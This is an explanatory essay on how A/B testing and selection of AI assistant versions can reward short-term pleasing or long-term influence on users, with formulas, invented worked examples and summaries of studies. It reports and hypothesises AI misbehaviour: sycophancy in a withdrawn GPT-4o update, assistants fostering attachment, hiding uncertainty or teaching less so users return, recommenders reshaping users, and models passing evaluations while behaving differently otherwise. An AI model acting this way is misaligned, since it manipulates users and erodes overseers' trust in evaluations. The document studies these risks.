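# Whether A/B testing of AI assistants rewards short-term pleasing or long-term influence on users

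## How companies test changes to AI assistants

Companies keep changing AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT after launch. They retrain the underlying model, rewrite the standing instructions it receives with every conversation, or add features such as memory of earlier chats. Before releasing a change to everyone, a company often runs an A/B test, in which it gives the change to a small share of users and compares them with users who still have the current version. Search engines, online shops and social networks were routinely running such tests long before chatbots became popular.

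A new version of an assistant can win an A/B test because users enjoy its replies more, or because more of them come back the following week. These results need not go together. A flattering reply can please a user without bringing them back, while a blunt correction can annoy someone who returns a month later because it was right. People may return because the assistant is useful, or out of habit or attachment. A company that picks versions by their test results is therefore also deciding, perhaps without meaning to, how far ahead to consider the consequences.

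### What an A/B test measures

Users who keep the current version form the control group and users who get the changed version form the treatment group, terms that come from medical trials. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of their textbook on online experiments, Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) recommend assigning users to groups at random and keeping each user in the same group on every visit.

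Random assignment matters because users who choose a feature differ from users who don't. Microsoft Office 365 subscribers who see more error messages and crashes cancel less often, because heavy users run into more errors and also have more reason to stay. If a company offered a new assistant to every user and compared those who switched with those who didn't, the comparison would be misleading in the same way, since the keenest users would probably switch first. Assigning users at random removes this problem, because the two groups then differ only by chance and by the version they use.

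Suppose a company picks two million users at random, gives half of them a new version of its assistant, and compares the two groups' results after two weeks. These figures are invented but realistic in size.

| Metric | Current version | New version | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the group | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | none |
| Thumbs-up, as a share of rated replies | 80% | 82% | +2 points |
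| Users who came back in days 8 to 14 | 400,000 (40.0%) | 403,000 (40.3%) | +0.3 points |
| Users active on day 14 | 250,000 | 251,500 | +1,500 |

The treatment effect is the difference a change causes in a metric, compared with the current version. Retention is the share of users who come back after a stated time, here during the second week. Daily active users, or DAU, is the number of people who use the product on a given day. The two metrics overlap, but DAU can rise when retention doesn't. For example, someone who goes from opening the assistant twice a week to four times a week raises the average DAU but was already counted as retained.

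The gain in retention, 0.3 points on a base of 40, is a relative improvement of 0.75%. That would be an ordinary result. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, draw on thousands of experiments at large companies and put typical effects under one percent, rarely above two or three. Effects this small are why the groups have to be so large. The usual rule of thumb is

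n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where n is the number of users each group needs, σ² is the variance of the metric and δ is the smallest effect the company wants to detect. The rule assumes the customary 5% threshold for statistical significance and an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ if it exists. For a yes-or-no metric with 40% "yes", the variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. With δ = 0.003, each group needs about 427,000 people. A test with 50,000 in each group would reliably pick up only gains of about 0.9 points, three times the size of this one.

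Real tests produce many metrics, and some will rise while others fall. Companies therefore try to choose a deciding metric beforehand, which the textbook calls the overall evaluation criterion. One of its examples is the number of days each user was active during the test. Companies also name guardrail metrics, which a change must not make worse. In 2012 Microsoft's search engine Bing tested longer headlines on its advertisements, and revenue rose by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Revenue alone would have been a poor criterion, since a company can always raise it temporarily by covering the page with advertisements. The result counted as a success because the measures of user experience did not fall significantly.

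The same case shows why companies trust tests over opinions. The headline idea had sat in a backlog for more than six months because nobody thought much of it. At Microsoft, only about a third of tested ideas improved the metric they were meant to improve, and in heavily tuned products such as Bing and Google, the rate for some measures is 10 to 20%. People in the industry therefore have good reason to doubt their own taste, but with an assistant, that doubt also gives less weight to an employee's view that a winning version sounds wrong.

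### Training a model and choosing a finished one

User reactions can shape an assistant at two different points, and discussions of flattery in chatbots often run them together.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. The company starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and an adjustment makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores, called reward signals, cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The choice of signals and the weight of each shape the model's final behaviour.

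The other point is selection, which begins when a version is finished. The company uses A/B test results, among other things, to decide whether to release the new version or keep the old one. The test doesn't change either model, so selection can favour only behaviour that some candidate already has, whereas training can build up a behaviour step by step.

Companies can use the same data to train a model and to choose which version to release. When OpenAI trained the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users. OpenAI's A/B tests also recorded these ratings, so a thumbs-up could push the model towards agreeable replies in training and then count in the agreeable model's favour when versions were compared.

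Companies can also use A/B tests to measure something other than what users like or how often they return. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy, meaning flattery and agreement at the expense of truth or the user's interests, and used that score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI then measured sycophancy again on live traffic from early A/B tests. In a random sample of replies, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI called the measurement preliminary.

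### Four checks on a ChatGPT update

In May 2025, OpenAI published a detailed account of how an assistant gets from training to release. At that time, a candidate model went through four kinds of checks.

Offline evaluations test the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. They involve no live users, and OpenAI treats the scores as a stand-in for how useful people will find the model.

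Experts inside the company also spend considerable time talking to each new model, a practice OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The testers know the company's rules for model behaviour well and judge whether the replies feel helpful and respectful, partly to catch problems that automated scores and A/B tests would miss.

In May 2025, the safety evaluations that could block a release at OpenAI dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. It used its hallucination and deception evaluations more to track overall progress than to block launches, and it had no evaluation for sycophancy at this stage.

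A small number of users receive the candidate in an A/B test only after the safety checks. OpenAI says that in this test it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side replies users prefer, and usage patterns.

Users give ratings and side-by-side choices just after reading a reply, so anything the test records about later effects must come from usage patterns. That term could cover anything from the number of messages in a session to a visit two weeks later. OpenAI's description does not specify which patterns it means, how long the test runs or how much weight each measure gets, so outsiders can tell from it only that return visits might count.

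OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a newer check, which takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the candidate write a new one. Across about 1.3 million conversations with several versions of GPT-5, this method estimated how often 20 kinds of undesired behaviour would occur after release, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5. It makes offline testing far more realistic, but it examines a single reply that no user reacts to, so only live tests can detect a change in the person.

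In September 2025, OpenAI announced the purchase of Statsig, whose software runs A/B tests. OpenAI writes in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* that the platform had already "played a central role in how we ship and learn quickly".

### How many tests companies run

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. It puts the number of experiments at 10,000 to over 100,000 a year for platforms with more than ten million monthly users. Booking.com runs more than 25,000, Microsoft around 100,000, and Meta has spoken of hundreds of thousands. In 2018, thirteen organisations together counted a little over 100,000 tested changes in a year. Kohavi and colleagues point out that Microsoft alone now tests about that many.

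These totals include every sort of change, even to the colour of a link, so they are not counts of model versions. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, though each combined many minor adjustments that the company had often tested separately. AI companies have kept the older platforms' working method. When a company runs thousands of tests, its staff cannot debate each result from scratch, so they base much of each decision on a metric they agreed on in advance. Small gains on that metric can then accumulate. At Bing, a team of several hundred people aims to raise one metric by 2% a year through the combined treatment effects of everything it ships.

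### Pleasing, influence and habit

Short-term pleasing is behaviour that raises the user's approval of a reply or a session, whatever its later effects. Sycophancy is the notorious form, but a clear and friendly explanation also counts. The term does not imply harm, only that approval is measured no later than the end of the session.

Long-term influence is a lasting change that the assistant causes in what users want, believe or habitually do. It too can be good or bad. For example, a student might write better essays after practising with an assistant, while another user might gradually stop taking problems to friends.

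Habit formation is one kind of long-term influence, in which past use increases the desire for future use, whether or not that use does the person good. Retention figures count two people the same way if both open an assistant every morning, even if one relies on it for good translations of foreign-language contracts at work and the other no longer has a particular purpose and opens it out of habit, with a coffee.

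People can return to an AI assistant because it helps them, as they do to a dictionary or a good doctor. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because a return shows that the product was useful enough to come back to. It treats time spent differently, saying that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. Return is some evidence of usefulness, since users are mostly free to leave and an assistant that kept giving useless answers would lose many of them. But people also return for other reasons, so inferring usefulness from return is less reliable than predicting return from usefulness. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in treating return as a sign of usefulness. It expects people whom ChatGPT helps to subscribe "for the long haul", and its *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*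 presents record numbers of daily and weekly users as a mark of success.

### What sets the time horizon

The time horizon of a company's testing depends on how long it runs the test, which metric it uses, and its launch rule, which sets the conditions a version must meet for release and who may block it.

A company can observe only what happens while a test is running, and tests in the industry typically last between a few days and a few months.

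Depending on the metric, a test can tell a company about effects over a longer or shorter period than the test itself. Kohavi, Tang and Xu say the deciding metric should be one that a company can measure during the experiment and believes drives its long-term goals. Sigerson and colleagues describe the standard problem as using seven days of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a change will affect daily active users after six months. They add that a similar problem may exist for chatbots. If the prediction is sound, a company can use a one-week test to judge a change by its effect at six months. A company could also run a test for a year and decide it on thumbs ratings, but it would learn only how people felt about each reply as they read it.

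The launch rule determines whether any of this affects the release. Workshop participants described experimental results as one of several inputs, alongside judgements of drawbacks and benefits that the metrics leave out. Suppose that in the invented test, the share of users who return in the second week fell by 0.3 points while the share of thumbs-up ratings still rose by two. A company that releases whatever users rate higher would ship this version, but one that uses retention as a guardrail would not. If a company lets its expert testers veto a release, the outcome might depend on whether one of them found the new model a little too eager to agree.

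## How choosing among versions changes an assistant's behaviour

Changing a language model's training, or even one line of its standing instructions, can alter its replies on topics the engineers never had in mind, so a new version usually differs from the old one in many ways. Suppose the new version wins its A/B test because it explains tax rules more clearly, and it also happens to praise users more. The company releases the whole version, including the extra praise, so an assistant can pick up behaviour that nobody designed.

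### The comparison with evolution

Some writers on AI safety compare this process to evolution, where each update is like a mutation and the A/B test determines which mutations survive. If a company keeps only the updates that raise retention, the assistant gradually accumulates whatever traits raise it, even if the engineers made every update at random.

They also compare A/B testing to reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1. In the simplest case, training pushes the model towards responses that earn a 1 and ignores those that earn a 0. In an A/B test, the company adopts a proposed update if the metric rises and drops it otherwise. The parallel is fair, but an A/B test assigns credit much more crudely. Reinforcement learning scores many separate responses, so it tends to strengthen the specific behaviours that earn the reward. An A/B test produces one result for the whole update,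 including the parts that contributed nothing.

Making an assistant more helpful should raise retention, but it is hard to do. The argument lists easier changes that might also keep people coming back:

- agreeing with users and leaving their misconceptions alone
- ending a reply with a suggested follow-up question when the user already has a full answer
- saying "I don't know" less often, so that the user doesn't try a competitor
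- tolerating or encouraging users' one-sided emotional attachment to the assistant
- recommending a paid upgrade when a competitor offers the same feature free

More speculatively, a tutoring assistant might teach a little less in each session so that the student needs another one. These are predictions about what selection could favour, not evidence that any company's tests have produced such behaviours. Flattery can affect a user within one conversation, but attachment probably takes weeks, so a short test could miss it.

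People who make the comparison concede that the pressure is weak, because each test gives a yes or no answer, which is about one bit of information. A test gives a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. If a third of tested changes succeed, as at Microsoft, the average test gives 0.92 bits, and if a tenth succeed, it gives 0.47. Training on user ratings can draw on far more separate judgements. For this reason, the argument's proponents doubted in late 2025 that A/B tests had yet shaped assistants much.

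Counting bits measures how finely a company can choose among versions of an assistant, but not how much those versions differ. A single yes-or-no decision can replace a reserved assistant with an effusive one, so estimating the change in behaviour requires a separate calculation.

### How far a trait moves

Suppose a company has n finished versions, measures them all on the same metric and releases the one with the highest score. Take a trait that the company isn't trying to change, such as how often the assistant flatters people. On average, the released version will differ from the typical candidate by

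shift = i(n) × r × s

Here s is the spread (standard deviation) of the trait across the candidates, and r is the correlation between the trait and the measured metric. If scores follow a bell curve, the multiplier i(n) is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of n scores falls on average (the expected maximum of n standard normal draws). Animal breeders use a closely related formula to predict how one trait will change when they breed for another.

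With five versions, the winning score is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the trait rises linearly with the score, a version one standard deviation above the mean in score is on average r standard deviations above the mean in the trait. The formula multiplies these two numbers to get the winner's average lead in the trait, then multiplies by s to convert it to the trait's own units.

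The table uses r = 0.3, an invented value, so its figures are illustrative.

| Versions compared | i(n) | Shift in one launch | Shift after five launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 s | 0.8 s |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.25 s | 1.3 s |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.35 s | 1.7 s |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 s | 2.3 s |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 s | 3.8 s |

Suppose the candidates flatter the user in 10% of replies on average, with a spread of 2 percentage points. Choosing the best of five would raise the rate to about 10.7% after one launch and 13.5% after five. Most people would not notice the first increase. After the fifth launch, the typical released version would flatter users more often than about 96% of the original candidates did, even though no version was chosen for its flattery.

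The totals for five launches assume that the company builds each new batch of candidates from the last winner and that each batch varies as much as the one before. If the company starts from the same base model every time, the shifts don't accumulate. If the candidates become more alike, s shrinks and so does each shift.

Comparing 100 candidates instead of 5 only about doubles the shift per launch, while doubling the number of launches doubles the total shift. In practice, the company may test just one candidate and release it if it beats the current version. If such candidates are on average as good as the current version, the multiplier is 0.40, so five launches would move the trait by 0.6 s.

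The correlation r can also be zero or negative. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants used a standard chatbot and others a more sycophantic one. Without being told which model or prompt they had used, participants then said whether they would prefer the same chatbot or a different one for a future task, and some received their choice. If anything, participants disliked the more sycophantic chatbot, though the differences were quite small. The result is consistent with companies having already tuned their assistants to about the level of flattery that users prefer. Near that level, r would be close to zero, and selection on users' choices would stop adding flattery. The steady climb in the table would then apply only until flattery approached that level.

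### Noise and the time horizon

A test measures each version's effect on the metric with some random error, because each version gets a limited sample of users. Chance has nothing to do with how much a version flatters, so it dilutes the correlation between flattery and the score:

r = ρ × σ_true / √(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

Here ρ is the correlation with the version's true performance, σ_true is the spread of true performance across versions, and σ_noise is the typical error in measuring a single version.

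Suppose the versions' true second-week retention averages about 40%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and the trait's correlation with true retention, ρ, is 0.3. With a million users per version, the standard error is about 0.05 points, and the trait's correlation with measured retention, r, stays at 0.30. With 50,000 users the error is 0.22 points and r falls to 0.24. With 10,000 users the error is 0.49 points and r is 0.16, so selection moves the trait only about half as far as it would with a million users. Poor measurement therefore somewhat reduces unintended change in an assistant, but it also slows intended improvements that depend on selection.

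Noise also makes winners look better than they are. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows this on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. A company that published only the higher score would appear to have improved its model without changing it. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

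Meta tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing its Llama 4 models. The multiplier for the best of 27 is about 2.0, so a company that released the top scorer would shift any vote-winning trait by about twice r × s. Votes on the site record an immediate preference, so selecting on them mostly rewards short-term pleasing.

How far ahead the company looks changes only r in the formula, not the number of candidates or the spread of their traits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with thumbs-up ratings and 0.05 with second-week retention, while ending each conversation with a plan for tomorrow has a correlation of 0.05 with ratings and 0.3 with retention. Given the same five versions, a company choosing by ratings would shift flattery by 0.35 s and hardly affect the plans. A company choosing by retention would do the reverse. Running a test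 for longer also changes r, since slow effects have more time to show up in the metric.

### When selection rewards changing the users

The discussion so far assumes that each user's tastes are fixed. But an assistant can also change its users, who may then score it more highly. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning system comes to exploit this.

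Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. For example, a news website might score its recommendation system by how accurately it predicts what readers will click. The system can raise its score by predicting better, which is all the site's owners want, but also by making readers easier to predict, for instance by driving away those with unusual tastes.

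Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when it exists but the system learns as if it didn't. Training that rewards a recommender only for the current click hides the incentive to change readers, because the benefit comes with later clicks. Most recommender systems in use optimise only for such immediate results, according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

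Krueger and colleagues asked whether the incentive would stay hidden after they added an outer loop, a second layer of optimisation that compares whole learners. They mainly used population-based training, in which many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, the outer loop replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then makes small random changes to the learners' settings, such as how fast they learn. Each learner still trains only on its immediate reward.

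One test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better by cooperating. Each learner played against its own previous move. Defecting raised the present payoff by 0.5 but lowered the next one by 1, so a learner that always defected earned −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperated earned 0. Since the learners trained only on the present payoff, they should have learned to defect, and without the outer loop they almost always did. With the outer loop, large populations and frequent copying, they often learned to cooperate, because the loop copied learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. Krueger and colleagues had not changed the payoffs or trained any learner to value the future.

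In another test, learners predicted two random numbers instead of playing a game. The best prediction for both was zero, but if a learner predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable on the next turn. Ordinary training produced predictions near zero. With the outer loop, learners often made a worse prediction on one turn and did better on the next.

Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop compared learners after every step, which should have made it as short-sighted as the learners. Krueger and colleagues proposed two mechanisms and tested each separately. The first is that the outer loop can take account of payoffs further into the future than the learners do. With a different outer loop that added up payoffs over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. The second is correlation. A learner that cooperates now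 probably cooperated a moment ago, so its present payoff already includes the benefit. To test this, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. Starting from a specially chosen point, 10 of 30 learners still ended up cooperating most of the time, even with no weight on future payoffs.

Through the correlation mechanism, an A/B test can reward long-term influence even if the company records only users' same-day reactions. Once a test has run for three weeks, the new version has had three weeks to change the users whose reactions are recorded, so a habit formed in the first week can raise the score in the third.

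Random assignment limits this effect because both groups start with the same history, so a new version gets credit only for changes it causes after the test begins. Influence that benefits a version only after the test gives it no advantage in that test, and the company may have replaced the version by then. Krueger and colleagues tried a deliberate form of this protection called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefits of a learner's actions go to its successor. In the two simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level without an outer loop, although the behaviour still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and copying at every step.

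They also built a crude simulation of a news site, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic. How often each type of reader visited depended on how much they liked what the site had shown them. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, and in half the experiments an outer loop copied the most accurate ones every ten steps.

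The outer loop produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also made the readership change faster and readers' interests drift further. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop changed their readers more than those without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the incentive. Context swapping did not help here, probably because the groups of readers became so different that a recommender suited to one group no longer suited the next.

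These results show that selection can reward a system for changing its users even if it is trained without regard to future outcomes. They give little evidence of how strongly release decisions at real companies do so, because Krueger and colleagues built the changes in readers into their simulation, and the outer loop intervened far more often than a company launches a model.

Later work on performative prediction, the study of models that change the populations they make predictions about, covers more realistic cases. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses populations that shift partly because of the deployed model and partly for outside reasons. An assistant's users are such a population, because they also respond to exams, news and rival products. Comparing this year's users with last year's would mix the assistant's effects with these outside ones, whereas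 a control group separates them for as long as the test lasts.

### Repeated selection on live chatbots

Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash, has published results from selecting versions by user retention. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight rounds of changes to the chatbot's standing instructions. In each round, AI agents analysed recent conversations and proposed revisions. After clinical review, the company tested one to three of these against the current version for about 48 hours. It excluded any that did worse on its safety or sycophancy checks, then adopted the one with the largest gain in next-day retention. If none improved retention, it kept the current version.

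Seven of the eight rounds produced a winner. Multiplying the measured gains together gives a 29.4% relative increase in next-day retention, but that figure is inflated by the luck that helped each version win. After correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues estimate a gain of 13.2%, or about 1.6% per round. Only two rounds gave a convincing result on their own, but the small, uncertain gains added up to an effect clearly above zero, as the formula predicts.

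It is less clear whether the users benefited. The company chose retention partly because it can record return visits without asking users to fill in surveys. It also cites evidence that heavier users of Ash improve more on a standard depression questionnaire, but this is only an association, and people who are already recovering might find it easier to keep using an app. The sycophancy check stopped the company from adopting a version that scored worse on flattery, but it could miss slower kinds of influence.

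Meta has published a larger example. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 generations of the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was to increase engagement. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta ran seven-day A/B tests of eight new models, and seven of the models raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in engagement breadth and 19.4% in engagement depth.

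Most of that improvement probably came from training, since the test rejected only one of eight candidates. Meta's candidates did well because the team had already trained them towards engagement, mainly using paid annotators' rankings of how engaging replies were. The team also chose training examples using predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

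Nie and colleagues also filtered out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the model wouldn't learn to win annotators' comparisons by writing longer or more cheerful-looking messages. Over the same period, the rate at which the models followed instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%. Optimising for engagement does not have to make other qualities worse, at least while there is still room to improve on both.

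### How far the analogy holds

Both companies' versions differ from random mutations in evolution because developers usually make a change for a reason. Such a change can shift the average candidate before any selection takes place. The total change in a trait is then the developers' shift plus i(n) × r × s. Training against flattery, as with GPT-5, can outweigh selection. For example, deliberately reducing flattery by 0.5 s per launch would more than cancel the 0.35 s increase from choosing the best of five.

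Companies also compare few finished models, so the shift per launch is small. But OpenAI often tests the parts of an update separately, so a single launch may combine the results of many earlier rounds of selection. The formula handles these combinations badly because it assumes that effects add up. OpenAI's early assessment of its April 2025 GPT-4o update was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, may together have made the model sycophantic.

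Unlike evolution, AI development includes selection by human judgement. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training and deployment shape AI systems, treats developers' checks as another selection pressure, which often works against the incentives in training. A model may earn high rewards by exploiting a flaw in its scoring and then fail when staff examine it or simply talk to it. The essay adds that developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes may end up with one that behaves well only in evaluations. A capable model that was trying to get deployed would be especially likely to pass.

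Expert judgement can also limit selection for retention, provided that the company lets it override the metrics. It should work best on conspicuous traits. An expert who spends an afternoon with a new version may well notice that it flatters users, but probably won't notice that it suggests a follow-up question in 34% of conversations instead of 31%, and can't observe an attachment that takes a month to form. If experts veto the versions that seem wrong to them and the company then picks the remaining version with the best retention, selection will act mainly on differences too small or too slow for the experts to notice.

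## What a short test sees and what it misses

A one-week A/B test, like an expert's afternoon trying out a new version, misses effects that take longer to develop. How far into the future a company can measure effects depends on what it assigns at random and how long it keeps the groups separate.

### What the company assigns at random

When ChatGPT shows a user two replies and asks which is better, OpenAI learns only the user's immediate reaction. The user has read both replies, so a return visit the next day can't count in favour of either one. Collecting these choices for a year would give the company more reactions of the same kind. This limit also gives some protection against rewarding long-term influence, because if a model has given users a taste for flattery, an equally flattering rival benefits just as much.

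Google's search advertising team has used assignment by the day to separate immediate reactions from learned ones. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two experiments that run side by side with the same change, such as a page with more advertisements. One experiment keeps the same browsers on the changed page for the whole period. The other draws a new random set of browsers every day from a large pool that otherwise gets the ordinary page. On any given day both groups see the same page, so a difference in how they react must come from what they saw earlier:

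effect on people who keep the change = immediate effect + learned effect

effect on people drawn afresh each day = immediate effect

Subtracting one from the other leaves the learned effect, which directly measures long-term influence. Google did this for ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click on ads drifted towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had been seeing. The drift roughly followed an exponential curve, with the same learning rate for all ten changes. An AI company could compare people who have used a flattering version for two months with people who first use it today. If the long-standing users rate the same flattery more highly, the version has changed their taste.

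Most A/B tests assign each user to a group, so the company can measure anything that happens by the last day, but effects often continue after that. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a 47-day test on Bing, after which the two groups continued to differ in sessions per user for about three weeks. In another case, a bug gave one group a very poor experience, and the group had not fully recovered three months later.

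For the Bing team, these lasting effects were a nuisance. Its system reused the same groups of users for the next experiment, where the leftover differences looked like effects of the new change. The team solved this by reshuffling users before each experiment, so that people affected by the old one were equally common in both new groups. Reshuffling makes the next comparison fair, but it also breaks up the groups whose differences showed the earlier version's lasting influence. Google's team kept the groups together after a test, gave both the same version, and treated any remaining difference as the lasting effect it wanted to measure.

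A company can measure longer-term effects with a holdout, a group of users who stay on the old version for months. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook keeps one group of users out of all its tests to measure the tests' combined effect. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), platforms commonly decide launches on tests of one to two weeks and judge teams over six to twelve months by comparison with a holdout.

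A holdout of this kind can show that a year of changes did harm without showing which change was responsible. In *What is a Holdout Group?*, Spotify reports cases in which experiments that were each positive had a negative combined effect over months. Holdouts also cost money and lose goodwill, because the company must maintain the old version and withhold improvements from the people who stay on it. For an AI assistant, that would mean running an old model for some users.

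Once everyone has the new version, no comparison group is left to separate the assistant's influence from outside events.

### Why most tests last a week or two

According to the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues reported in August 2026, tests typically last between three days and three months, though the long end of that range is unusual. In a survey of 13 organisations, most tests ran for two weeks or less, and among companies that use commercial testing software the median is typically one to three weeks. Social networks can often finish a test within a week because people open them so often, while travel sites must wait longer for people to book trips. An assistant that people open every day is closer to a social network. At least seven of the platforms sometimes test a single feature for three months or more, but the workshop participants agreed that they could not routinely run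 tests long enough to observe the quarterly and annual outcomes they care about.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* that a long test ties up users needed for other tests and delays the next version of the product. The delay is especially awkward for AI companies. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and at that pace it would have released at least two newer versions before a six-month test of one version ended.

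One might expect a longer test to pay for the delay with a more precise answer. For many metrics, such as the share of results that people click, it does. For sessions per user, Kohavi and colleagues found that it doesn't. The margin of error on a percentage change is roughly proportional to

CV / √n

where n is the number of users and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the spread between users divided by the average. A longer test brings in more users, so n rises. But the number of sessions also spreads out between heavy and light users faster than the average grows, so CV rises too. Over 31 days at Bing, the ratio changed by less than 10%. Only more users per day would have made the estimate sharper.

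Bing still ran tests for more than a week, partly because of the risk that an effect would arrive late. Tests need at least a week because people behave differently at weekends. Stopping sooner is also risky because early results are noisy. Suppose a change has no effect and the test runs for 21 days. After one day, the typical error is √21, or about 4.6, times what it will be at the end, so the first day's result has a 67% chance of lying outside the final 95% margin of error. After two days the chance is still 55%. As the data accumulate, the running average drifts back towards zero, which looks like a trend. Kohavi and colleagues show a chart from a test in which both groups had the same version, and the result climbs steadily for four days and seems about to turn positive.

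### A worked example

The workshop's standard problem is to predict DAU after six months from seven days of data. This is difficult because some effects on DAU build up slowly. Participants said that on social networks, the effect of a change in content ranking can take around a month to reach half its eventual size.

If the rest of the effect arrives at the same steady rate, the share that has appeared by day t is

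share = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

This gives 15% of the eventual effect at day 7, 28% at day 14, 48% at day 28 and 88% at day 90. A two-week test would therefore understate it by a factor of more than three.

The table uses illustrative figures to show how much two invented versions of an assistant gain over the current one, both on a single day and on average over the test so far. Version A flatters users. It raises DAU by 1% on the first day, but people tire of it and the gain halves every 30 days. Version B encourages a habit, perhaps by helping people plan the next day. Its gain starts at zero and builds towards 2%, with the remaining gap halving every 30 days.

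| Day | A, on that day | B, on that day | A, average so far | B, average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.85% | 0.30% | 0.92% | 0.15% |
| 14 | 0.72% | 0.55% | 0.85% | 0.29% |
| 28 | 0.52% | 0.95% | 0.74% | 0.53% |
| 90 | 0.13% | 1.75% | 0.42% | 1.16% |
| 180 | 0.02% | 1.97% | 0.24% | 1.53% |

A leads on daily figures until about day 17.5, when 2^(−t/30) = 2/3 and the two effects are equal. If the company averages over the whole test, A's strong start still counts, and B overtakes it only at about day 38. An analyst running a four-week test could therefore pick either version, depending on whether they use the last day's figures or the average.

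B's effect is also harder to detect early in a test. By the rule of thumb for sample size, halving an effect quadruples the number of users needed to detect it. Only 15% of B's effect has arrived by day 7, so detecting it then takes about 45 times as many users as detecting the full effect. If a quarter of users are active on a given day, detecting B's full effect would take about 120,000 people in each group, but detecting B's effect would take 5.4 million on day 7, about 1.6 million on day 14 and about 530,000 on day 28. Detecting A's effect on day 7 would take only about 660,000. With a million users in each group, a one-week test would probably detect A's gain and show no effect from B.

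Both versions beat the current one on every day of the example, so neither effect changes sign, but their ranking does change. Experts who say that sign reversals are rare are talking about whether a change helps or hurts compared with the current version. A company choosing between two promising candidates can still pick the one that will raise DAU less.

Releasing A would not reduce DAU, but the assistant would keep flattering users long after the gain that led to A's release had disappeared.

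### Effects that fade and effects that grow

Version A shows a novelty effect: the treatment effect is large at first because the change is new, then shrinks. The opposite pattern, in which people need time to get used to a change before they benefit from it, is called a primacy effect.

Microsoft once tested a page that introduced new features when users first opened an updated application, with about 300,000 people in each group. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) reports that a statistical check on the trend detected users adjusting during the first week. By the end of the third week, neither the effect on page views nor the adjustment was significant. Other changes have a lasting effect. When Microsoft made the Hotmail link on its MSN home page open in a new window, users clicked it repeatedly at first, probably out of surprise. The excitement faded, but the long-term effect was still positive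 and Microsoft kept the change.

Experts disagree about how much this matters. Most participants in the 2026 workshop thought effects commonly change in size after the first few days, and one platform discards the data from those days. Others said novelty would not usually change the decision. Kohavi and colleagues argued in 2012 that most suspected cases are noise of the kind described above. They found that significant positive effects more often grew over time, and negative ones more often became more negative.

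Subscriptions add another delay. If people pay for an assistant every 30 days and their renewal dates are spread evenly, a two-week test includes a renewal date for only about 47% of them, and some of those will have used the new version for just a day or two when they decide whether to renew. Sigerson and colleagues mention billing cycles as one reason retention is hard to measure in a test of ordinary length.

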